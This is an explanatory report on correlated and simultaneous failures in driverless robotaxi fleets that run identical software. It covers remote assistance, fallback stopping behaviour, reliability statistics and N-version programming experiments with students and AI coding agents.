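# Correlated failures in vehicle fleets that run the same AI software, and how degraded operation should be designed for them

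## How a driverless fleet shares its software and what a car does when it cannot go on

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Passengers order it through an app, and the company behind the app runs a fleet of them, often hundreds in a single city. An automated driving system (ADS) does the driving. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rule text of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), defines an ADS as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task consists of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to whatever appears on it. It does not include choosing the destination or scheduling the trip.

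An ADS drives only within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which its developer built it. These include the geographic area, types of road, range of speeds, weather and time of day. A robotaxi's ODD might include all of a city's streets in rain but none of them in snow. If snow begins to fall during a trip, the car is then outside its ODD wherever it is in the city.

Eventually a car also loses a sensor or meets a scene that its software cannot resolve. Engineers call it graceful degradation when a machine falls back to reduced but still safe operation instead of failing outright, as when an airliner with one dead engine flies on to the nearest airport. Unlike the airliner, a robotaxi can stop, and its stopped state is called the minimal risk condition (MRC). California DMV defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip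 cannot or should not continue. The state's older wording asked only for a "low-risk operating condition", which a slowly moving car could arguably have met. California updated its rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists reasons for ending a trip that include mechanical breakdown, failure of the automated driving system (ADS) and departure from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system is designed to drive in.

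Robotaxis are Level 4 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineering body. At that level the automated driving system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself, since nobody sits behind the wheel to take over. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the first global rules for such systems were adopted in June 2026. The rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for much the same idea.

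### What one trip has in common with all the others

When a passenger orders a robotaxi, the operator's cloud service, a set of servers in a data centre, picks a car and sends it the address. The same service dispatches every other car in the fleet and can also pass on orders from outside the company. Under California's rules, for example, police or fire officials can issue an emergency geofencing message that directs an operator's cars to leave or avoid an area.

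Each car stores a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and traffic signals, and every car in the city's fleet has the same version. Neural networks use data from the car's cameras and other sensors to identify pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles and predict where they will go. Training fixes the networks' weights, the very large set of numbers that store what they have learned, and the operator copies the same weights into every car. The cars therefore tend to misread an unusual scene in the same way, while human drivers' mistakes vary more. Small differences in viewing angle or light can still lead cars with the same weights to different answers.

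Engineers also write rules by hand, which run alongside the networks. Waymo, the Alphabet company with the largest American fleet, has its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Such a rule applies at every junction in every city at once. The operator sends weights, rules and maps to the cars in over-the-air software updates. A careful operator makes a staged release, giving the new version to a small part of the fleet first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. But a release is meant to put the same software on every car, so they all end up with any faults the tests missed.

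During the ride, the car also sends the operator fleet telemetry over a mobile network. This is data about the car's state, its events and its requests for help. Halfway through our trip, a removal van blocks the lane and a man in the road waves the car towards the wrong side of the street. The car requests remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer its queries or suggest a path while the ADS keeps driving. AVSC (2023), a best practice from the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, calls the situations that prompt such requests "triggers". BSI (2023) excludes the driving task itself, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from the term "remote assistance".

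In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey's questions to seven operators made it clearer how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the truck operator's specialists only give information and advice, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo told Markey that its agents work as a common pool. An agent answers a request from one car, usually within seconds, then returns to a "work assignment pool" to wait for a request from any other. The agents work at four sites, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and if one site fails, the others take over its work. Each agent may handle only the kinds of request for which Waymo has certified them, and the hardest cases go to a team based entirely in the United States.

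Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. This ratio need not be a problem on an ordinary day, because cars resolve most of their requests themselves before an agent answers, and they send some requests even when they could proceed with confidence. But how long a car waits for an answer depends on how many others are requesting help at the same time.

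The operators also say that the ADS filters out bad advice, and Waymo writes that it checks this function in every release cycle. Senator Markey's office argues that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on the claim that the cars ignore dangerous suggestions. Any gap in the filter would be present in every car that runs the same software.

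The last shared part is the set of fallback rules in every car, which determine how long the car waits for an answer, when it gives up on the trip and where it tries to stop. These rules and any rules for the fleet as a whole make up the degradation policy. A fallback rule can work as intended in each car and still produce a poor result when several hundred cars apply it in the same part of town.

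### The ladder of reduced behaviour

A car in trouble can respond in several ways, which run roughly from driving on more cautiously to standing still until someone comes to fetch it. It can skip steps in this sequence, and it may well keep moving while it waits for advice. Each response depends on assumptions about the street and the people who are supposed to help.

| Step | What the car does | Assumption about traffic | Assumption about help |
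|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Drives on at lower speed with larger gaps | Others can follow or overtake a slow car | None |
| Ask for help | Sends a request and waits, or continues cautiously | A pause of some seconds does no harm | The network works and a qualified agent is free |
| Pull over | Leaves the lane and stops at the kerb, on a shoulder or in a car park | There is free space nearby and a gap through which to reach it | Someone will deal with the car later, without urgency |
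| Stop in lane | Stops where it is, with hazard lights on | Others see the car and can get round it | Someone will deal with the car soon |
| Await retrieval | Stays put until staff or a tow truck arrive | The road stays passable in the meantime, also for the truck | A crew is free and close |

Asking for help is mostly harmless for a single car. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argued in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that remote assistance serves availability, not safety, so frequent calls are a matter of cost. He worries about the car that should call but doesn't, because it is "driving confused without realizing it". Asking for help therefore also assumes that the ADS can recognise its own confusion. If it can't, the car never starts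 the steps for degraded operation.

If nobody answers, the vehicle has to act without help. An Aurora truck would then carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, and Waymo writes that its cars can drive on without a connection until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, names an automated pullover as an example of an MRC in its own letter to Markey. At the fleet level, Zoox also writes that supervisors monitor how busy the remote staff are, and that when the load gets too high, the company can call in more staff, move work to another centre or offer fewer cars to the public. Offering fewer cars reduces demand for remote help before any car is in trouble, though it does little for the cars already on the road.

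Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2022), proposed a hierarchy of stopping places that rises from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park, or even the front of a hospital emergency department. He also gives cases in which the lane is the best place available. A driveshaft may break in heavy traffic, so that the car cannot reach the shoulder, or a blizzard may close a narrow road to everybody. In his third case, a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors. The car could still roll to the shoulder, but the automated driving system can no longer tell whether the way is clear, so it stops in the lane. Whether that last stop counts as a minimal risk condition (MRC) is disputed. The answer also affects the records, since SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) noted that the UN text did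 not require a report when a car reaches an MRC in an unsafe place.

Retrieval is the slowest step, and some operators have built ways to avoid it. Tesla lets its remote staff take direct control of a car as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and going no faster than 10 mph, so that a badly placed car need not wait for a first responder or company employee to reach it. Waymo has a narrower tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep from the adjacent lane onto the shoulder of a high-speed road. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Both tools need a working connection and a person for each car, so they help most when few cars are stuck.

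The table doesn't show a problem that arises only when many cars pull over at once. The first car assumes that ordinary traffic has left a kerb space free, but by the time the fortieth car pulls over in the same street, the other thirty-nine may have taken the free spaces.

### Repeated and simultaneous failure

When several units fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In a fleet of cars, it can take two different forms, and an invented example of each follows.

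Suppose a fleet's neural networks mistake the mirror-polished tank of a milk tanker for open space because the steel reflects the road. A car in Phoenix brakes late behind such a tanker. Eleven days later another car does the same in Atlanta, and the month after that it happens in Los Angeles. In a repeated failure like this, the same latent fault appears in different cars at different times, whenever one of them meets the condition that exposes it. Each event looks like a local mishap and has little effect on the rest of the city.

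Suppose a mobile network goes down across one district at half past five. Within a minute, 200 cars lose their connection, and all of them follow the same rule and look for a place to pull over. The kerbs have room for 60, so the other 140 stop in the lane, although no car has a defect in the usual sense. This is simultaneous failure, in which many cars fail within minutes of each other because one trigger reaches them all.

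Identical software cannot cause the second kind of event on its own, because what a car does also depends on what its sensors and its connection deliver at that moment. Two identical cars in different streets receive different images, so a fault in how the software interprets polished tankers has no effect on a car that has no such tanker in front of it.

A rough calculation shows that cars sharing such a fault would almost never fail together. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If one ride in 100,000 meets the polished tanker, the fault would appear somewhere in the state about once every two days. If the encounters are independent and spread evenly over the day, the chance that another follows within ten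 minutes of a given one is about 1 in 280.

To fail at the same time, the cars also need a shared trigger. It can come from outside, like a flood or the power cut that preceded the stoppage of Waymo cars in San Francisco in December 2025 (many robotaxis have also stopped at once in Wuhan). It can also come from the operator, if a faulty map goes out to every car in the same hour or a server stops responding. A clock change can be a trigger too, because a program that mishandles the switch to winter time will do so in every car in a time zone at the same second.

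Shared software isn't strictly necessary for a correlated failure either. The San Francisco blackout also forced the city's light rail and the regional rail system, which don't use Waymo's software, to curtail their service. Identical software makes the vehicles' responses more uniform. Human drivers at a junction where the signals are out hesitate, wave each other through, turn round or take a risk, and this variety keeps some of the traffic moving. Cars with one set of fallback rules are much more likely to make the same choice and to send their requests for help to the same few people.

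A stopped car can then cause others to stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith observed that some of the San Francisco robotaxis were blocking others, and that this is hard to undo if the operator's system treats each car as independent. The second car in such a queue has no fault and needs no advice, because it is only waiting for the first car to move.

### How large the fleets have become

With twenty test cars in a city, a simultaneous stop is a nuisance that a few tow trucks can clear. The present fleets are of another order. Waymo does not publish exact numbers by city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays an estimate by Bloomberg from September 2026:

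| Metropolitan area | Estimated Waymo cars | Service area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 |

San Francisco has the most cars, but on these figures Los Angeles has about twice as many per square kilometre (roughly 3, compared with 1.5 in San Francisco). Actual densities vary much more, because the cars gather where the passengers are.

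The total was roughly 4,000 in October, up from 3,000 in February. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Companies in this industry have fallen behind their fleet plans before.

Outside the United States, the main comparison is Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu. In August 2026, Baidu (2026) reported that the service reached 28 cities and had driven more than 240 million kilometres with no driver on board, but it did not give the number of vehicles. This omission matters because the number of cars in a city limits how many can stop there on the same evening, whereas the distance driven indicates how often a latent fault has had a chance to appear.

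## The mathematics of failures that cars have in common

If each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, the expected number of failures is one a day. This is true however the failures depend on each other, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. The average is therefore the same whether a car or two fails on most days or the whole fleet fails at once about every three years.

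### The same average with a different spread

Suppose first that the cars fail independently, as they would from punctures. The daily number of failures has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, which is about 1. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is a typical distance from the mean, measured in cars.) No car fails on about 37% of days, exactly one fails on another 37%, and ten or more fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years.

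Now suppose that punctures never happen, but all the cars depend on one server that crashes with a probability of 0.001 a day and stops the entire fleet. The mean is still 1 stopped car a day. The variance is 1,000² × 0.001 × 0.999, or 999. On average, no cars stop on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 stop on the remaining day. A passenger who books a single ride has the same chance of a breakdown in either fleet.

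Most real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. Let N be the number of cars, p the chance that any one of them fails, and r the correlation between two cars' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the total is the sum of the N individual variances, each p(1 − p), plus a covariance of rp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of cars:

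Variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Setting r = 0 and r = 1 gives the two variances above. When r = 0.01, the bracket is 10.99, so the variance is about 11 times its value at r = 0.

Nobody would notice such a correlation by watching two cars. If the first has failed, the chance that the second fails on the same day is p + r(1 − p), or about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. The effect becomes large only because there are 999 other cars, and it grows with the fleet. The multiplier would be 41 for a fleet of Waymo's present size, about 4,000 cars, and about 201 for the 20,000 it reportedly plans. These two figures assume the same correlation for every pair of cars, so they are too high for a company that operates in several cities, since a power cut in San Francisco doesn't turn off the traffic lights in Atlanta.

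### The share of failures that comes from shared causes

Engineers often use the beta-factor model to assess plants with duplicated equipment, such as a reactor with several cooling pumps. The model divides each unit's failures into those that affect it alone and those from a cause that disables every unit at once, and β is the share of the second kind. If each unit has a small probability p of failing, a shared cause disables all the units with a probability of about βp, and each unit fails by itself with a probability of about (1 − β)p.

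Two pumps that each fail with probability 0.001 would fail together once in a million demands if their failures were independent. If a shared cause accounts for 10% of each pump's failures (β = 0.1), they fail together about once in 10,000 demands. Adding a third or fourth pump of the same type hardly helps, because the shared cause disables it too. When failures are rare, β is almost equal to the correlation r, so a correlation of 0.01 could describe a fleet in which 99% of failures are separate mishaps and 1% come from events that stop every car.

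β is hard to estimate. In our fleet of 1,000 cars, β = 0.1 means that shared causes account for a tenth of all car failures in the long run. But since each shared event stops all 1,000 cars, those failures happen together on a single day about once every 27 years. An operator with this fleet has an 83% chance of seeing no such day in its first five years, in which case its own records would give an estimate of zero for β. A better estimate has to start from how often each of the parts that the cars share, such as servers, maps and networks, fails.

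The model also oversimplifies by assuming that a shared cause always stops every car. A mobile network outage in one district, for example, affects only the cars there.

### Inputs that are hard for every program

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) develops a more detailed model for a different problem. NASA was interested in having several teams separately write flight software to the same specification. All the programs run on the same input, and the majority result becomes the output. This method can be very reliable if the programs fail independently, and Eckhardt and Lee worked out the conditions under which they would.

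They considered all the programs that such teams might write. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of these programs that fail on it. Easy inputs have a θ near zero and hard ones a higher value. If x varies as it does in real use, the chance that one randomly chosen program fails is the mean of θ, which we can call p. Two programs chosen independently both fail on a particular x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

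P(both fail) = mean of θ² = p² + variance of θ

Two programs that each fail with probability p fail independently only if the probability that both fail is p², which requires every input to be equally hard. When some inputs are harder than others, even programs written by teams that never communicated will tend to fail on the same inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 0.4 probability of landing tails under one condition and 0.6 under another. One of the two conditions, each equally likely, applies to both coins. Each coin then lands tails half the time, but the probability that both land tails is 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. The excess of 0.01 is the variance of the probability of tails across the two conditions.

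When failures are rare, programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. In one invented but plausible case, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that no program fails on 98.98% of inputs and that between 1% and 10% of programs fail on each of the others, which gives an average failure chance of about 2 in 10,000. Their table implies that two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as independent ones. A majority vote among five programs would fail about 100 times less often than a single program, whereas independence would predict an improvement of more than 100,000 times. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) also measured more joint failures than independence predicts among programs written by AI agents, with 429 in a million test inputs against an expected 115 or so.

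### Why identical copies fail together, and why they often don't

Every car in a robotaxi fleet runs a copy of the same program. In the model, the population of programs has one member, so θ(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Since θ² = θ for both values, the mean of θ² equals the mean of θ, and P(both fail) is p. If one copy fails on an input, every other copy that receives the same input fails too, so the correlation is 1.

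The argument assumes that the program is deterministic, meaning that the same input and internal state always produce the same output. But copies in service often differ in state. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's review *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) describes records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely coupled machines. This setup tolerated 82% of the failures caused by software, because many faults took effect only in a particular machine state, which the second machine was not in. Small differences in input can also help. In an experiment cited in the review, a program that had failed was rerun on slightly altered input, and its probability of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

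Both findings suggest that a fault in perception will often not affect the second car at a junction, because its view differs slightly. A faulty map file or a clock change reaches every car in the same form, so it comes close to the extreme case in which all the cars fail together.

Next, suppose that the two cars receive independent inputs. Let F be the set of all inputs on which the software fails, and let p be the probability that a random input lies in F. Each car fails with probability p, and both fail with probability p × p. So identical copies fail independently on independent inputs, once we know p. Littlewood and colleagues explain how a systematic fault can produce random failures. The fault causes a failure every time the same circumstances recur, but those circumstances recur at random.

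The polished milk tanker in the previous section involves a fault of this kind. A large fleet encounters such faults quickly. Littlewood and colleagues report an analysis of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found had each occurred only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A single machine with such a fault would probably never show it, but 4,000 cars in constant use would encounter it about every 15 months.

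Actual inputs are neither identical nor independent. Two cars in the same town see different streets under the same weather. Let C stand for the conditions that they share on a given day and p(C) for a car's chance of failing under those conditions. If the cars otherwise fail independently, the calculation is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's, with the day in place of the input:

P(both fail) = p² + variance of p(C)

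The correlation r between two cars' failures is the variance of the failure probability across conditions divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average failure probability. The correlation is zero if the cars are equally likely to fail in all conditions, even if they fail often, and high if they drive very well in dry weather but poorly in sleet, even if they rarely fail on average.

Suppose it rains on one day in eleven, and each of our 1,000 cars fails with a probability of 0.011 on a rainy day and never fails on a dry one. The mean is again one failure a day, and r is still 0.01. On a rainy day about 11 cars stop, and hardly ever more than 20. The beta-factor fleet with β = 0.01 has the same mean, the same correlation and nearly the same variance, but all of its 1,000 cars stop together about once in 270 years. A city would have to prepare differently for the two fleets. Eckhardt and Lee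 doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together, and the same doubt applies to cars.

### Doubt about a rate that every car shares

Nobody knows p exactly, so the condition "once we know p" is never fully met. An operator that releases new software estimates p from tests, simulations and some experience with the previous version. This estimate may be too high or too low, and if it is too low, it is too low for all the cars because they run the same software.

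The law of total variance shows how much uncertainty about the crash rate adds to the variance of the number of crashes. The total variance is the average variance due to chance at a known rate, plus the variance of the expected number of crashes across the plausible rates. When crashes are rare and independent at any given rate, the first part is about equal to the expected number of crashes, m. If the standard deviation of our belief about the rate is half its mean, the second part is (0.5m)².

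| Expected crashes in a year | Variance from chance | Variance from doubt about the rate | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 5.9 | 59% |
| 100 | 100 | 2,500 | 51 | 51% |

If the operator knew the crash rate, tenfold growth would make the number of crashes much more predictable, cutting the standard deviation from 32% of the mean to 10%. Because the rate is uncertain, the standard deviation falls only from 59% of the mean to 51%, and further growth cannot bring it below 50%.

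Human drivers are easier to insure in this respect. An insurer with 1,000 customers might expect 100 crashes, though each driver's true crash rate could easily be 50% above or below the estimate. If the drivers' skills are unrelated, the worse-than-expected drivers offset the better ones, and the uncertainty about their rates adds only 2.5 to the variance of the total number of crashes. For 1,000 cars all running the same program, the same uncertainty adds 2,500.

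Shared software does have an advantage, since each car's record is evidence about all the others. Suppose the operator with 100 ± 50 expected crashes sees 20 in the first tenth of the year instead of 10. If its uncertainty about the expected number follows a gamma distribution, a common choice that simplifies the arithmetic, the new estimate is about 171 ± 35 for a full year at that rate. The relative uncertainty has fallen from 50% to about 20% in five weeks. A fleet a tenth of the size would need most of a year to learn as much, and an insurer learns almost nothing about its next customer from one human driver's crash. But the operator only learns by letting the crashes happen, and the next software release makes some of the knowledge obsolete.

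### What test miles can prove

It would be better to establish the rate of fatal events before the cars carry passengers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses a well-known calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. If p is this rate per mile, a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of driving n miles without a fatal event. This probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so after 275 million miles without a fatality, one can claim with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver.

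RAND's method ignores what engineers know before the test. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updating it with the test results. But few people can justify a complete prior, and an arbitrary choice may make the result too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what she can defend, for instance that she is 90% confident the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The method then uses the prior consistent with this statement that gives the least confidence after the test. She would need 69 million clean miles to make the same 95% claim, or 476 million if her prior confidence were only 10%.

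New software can raise the number of miles required. Suppose that version A has driven the 69 million miles and the operator replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is at least as safe, B needs no miles of its own. If she is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million, and if she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed. B can need more miles than A because she has a strong opinion about A's safety but only a weak comparison to go on for B. Littlewood and colleagues recommend that a conservative assessor follow a still stricter rule, treating software after a fix as a new program and counting only the failure-free operation since then.

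Such strictness seems warranted even when the new version is clearly better on average. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) retrained a neural network that sorts internet traffic into harmless sessions and attacks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 cases wrong that the old network had got right. Those cases were under half a percent of the total, and sorting internet traffic is a different task from driving. Still, an operator that sent out an update like this would install the new errors in every car along with the improvement.

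All of the mileages above were calculated on the assumption that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others. Zhao and colleagues concede that this may not be true. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) used a nuclear safety system to show that the assumption can make a reliability claim extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extended the analysis to autonomous vehicles.

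The model has two unknown numbers. One is x, the overall chance that a run of the software fails, where a run may be a single demand on a safety system or a mile of driving. The other is λ, the chance that a run fails if the previous run failed. If λ equals x, the runs are independent. If λ is larger than x, failures come in bursts and successes in long streaks. In the extreme case, λ is 1 and the first outcome repeats forever, so a system with a 10% chance of failure has a 90% chance of a clean record, however long the test. Something similar can happen in practice if the test routes are all easy or the instruments miss failures.

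The assessor may think positive correlation between runs very unlikely, but a test without failures can't rule it out. In one example, a system passes 100,000 runs without failure. If the assessor is certain that the runs are independent, she can claim with 99% confidence that the chance of failure is below 4.7 in 100,000. If she gives positive correlation a probability of just 0.35%, the best she can claim is that the chance of failure is below 1 in 10.

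The jump is so large because 99% confidence leaves room for only 1% doubt in total, and clean runs weaken the good explanation without weakening the explanation that the successes are correlated. A system that just meets the engineering goal in this example, a failure chance of 1 in 100,000, survives 100,000 runs only 37% of the time, so a clean record of that length counts against the good explanation. As the test continues, confidence rises to a peak, after which more clean miles lower it.

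Oddly, a few failures in a test can help build confidence. If outcomes repeated forever, a test could not contain both failures and successes, so a failure followed by a long run without failures rules out that extreme case. Confidence can then rise towards certainty, though each failure greatly increases the miles needed. The decline in confidence also doesn't occur if the software might be entirely free of faults, which is conceivable for a simple reactor protection system but not for the machine-learned parts of a car. Salako and Zhao stress that assuming independence sometimes does little harm, for instance when the assessor has very good grounds to exclude positive correlation.

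This result reflects the worst belief that the evidence permits, so it does not mean that a robotaxi becomes more dangerous with every failure-free mile. The model is also simple. It assumes that each outcome depends only on the one before, and it counts all failures of the type under study equally, however minor. The result is still an argument against safety cases based on mileage alone. An operator has to show separately that its test miles were representative and that it would have noticed failures.

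Salako and Zhao consider runs made one after another, whereas a fleet's cars drive at the same time, but the variance formula shows that correlation causes a similar loss of information. For example, 3,000 cars driving in Phoenix on the same dry day cover many miles, but provide only one day's sample of the weather. If failures in N cars have a pairwise correlation of r, the cars' average failure rate on one day is as informative as that of N/[1 + (N − 1)r] independent cars. For 1,000 cars and r = 0.01, that is about 91 independent cars. However large the fleet, this number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 100 in this example.

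### When a low rate per mile is enough

One objection is that this analysis concerns the spread in the number of crashes, while road users care about how many people get hurt. If robotaxis have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers, every mile they take over prevents some harm on average, no matter how the crashes cluster.

The objection is correct wherever harm is proportional to the number of failures. If each failure does harm c, the expected harm is cNp, which does not depend on r. Injuries from separate crashes fit this description well. A collision in Phoenix is no worse for the people in it because another happened in Los Angeles that morning, and the hospitals can treat the victims of both. A well-estimated rate per mile is therefore the right measure for comparing the expected toll of two fleets, or of a fleet and human drivers.

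The failure rate is not enough to estimate harm when the harm from one failure depends on how many others happen at the same time. If every stopped car delays every other, the harm grows roughly with the square of the number stopped. The average of that square is the variance of the number plus the square of its mean. For our 1,000 cars, it is about 2 a day if they fail independently, 12 if the correlation r between any two cars' failures is 0.01, and 1,000 if a single server stops them all, even though the failure rate per car and per mile is the same in all three cases.

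Limited capacity has a similar effect. Suppose that a city's tow crews can deal with 20 cars at a time and that harm begins with the twenty-first. (Models of traffic and queues treat the waiting in more detail.)

| Fleet of 1,000 cars | Mean failures per day | Variance | Mean cars per day beyond the first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 | 1 | practically 0 |
| Failures only on wet days, r = 0.01 | 1 | 11 | under 0.001 |
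| Mostly separate failures, β = 0.01 | 1 | 11 | 0.01 |
| One server stops all cars | 1 | 999 | 0.98 |

With the server, nearly all failures are beyond the crews' capacity. The two middle fleets have equal variances but differ on this measure by a factor of more than ten, because the crews can handle eleven failed cars on a wet day but could never handle a thousand in one day.

Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of stopped cars, in which case correlation is an advantage. The fleet with independent failures has at least one stopped car on 63% of days. If the operator's main cost is calling out a crew, whether for one car or for fifteen, it will prefer failures to happen on the same day.

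A crash rate also misses shared failures in which cars stop in a traffic lane without hitting anything. A fleet could go a year without a crash and still block an ambulance's route one evening. To judge that risk, a city would need to know the largest number of cars that stood still at the same time in any one district, and for how long.

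## Experiments on whether different software fails on the same cases

An operator worried about one model failing in every car could add a second, different model. Each car could run both models and compare their outputs, or half the fleet could run each model. Either way, the second model helps only when it succeeds on an input where the first fails. Researchers have measured how often that happens since the 1980s, at first with ordinary programs and more recently with neural networks.

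### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming uses several separately written programs for the same task. In an early example, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. In another, railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red when two programs disagreed. Reliability calculations for such systems assume that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

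Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen geometric conditions (for instance, whether certain points fit into a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 output values with those of a well-tested reference program, counting any deviation as a failure.

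The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs per million. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, a figure derived from the paper's test statistic. They did so on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

The overlap varied widely between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those inputs, although less than one shared failure would be expected if the programs failed independently. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any Virginia program.

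The number of mistakes that programs share is a poor guide to how often they fail together. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times.

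### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the study. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics blamed the results on a casual programming process, too few acceptance tests and a problem too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to a stricter UCLA experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

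Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiment had counted faults, whereas independence concerns failures on the same input. In their own experiment, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs had caused programs to fail together. They added that the UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the programs could differ little. A NASA group had since rejected the assumption of independent failures for 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's. The group was led by David Eckhardt, whose model of hard inputs appears in the previous section, and included John Kelly, one of the critics.

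Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the programs make the same error, so different errors on the same input should not count as a failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a majority produces no result, which is also a failure. Joseph's distinction still matters for a car, because it can slow down or ask for help when its two models disagree, but comparing them won't reveal an error if both give the same wrong output.

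The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines prove little about other software, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to this one problem. Diversity still helped in their experiment. A majority vote among three of their programs failed in about 4 of 100,000 cases, roughly 18 times less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that the vote would have failed about 640 times less often.

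### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. The 48 programs that passed the entry test came from five coding tools and were written in three programming languages. Many programs, including some in each language, made the same mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them, which can be different. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages whose failures could be correlated, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

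Majority votes among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. One very poor program produced more than half of all single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a trio 419 times. Voting removed the failures of the occasional bad program but hardly reduced those caused by the mistake that many programs shared.

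In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from the same model, the share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

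### Object detectors in a driving simulator

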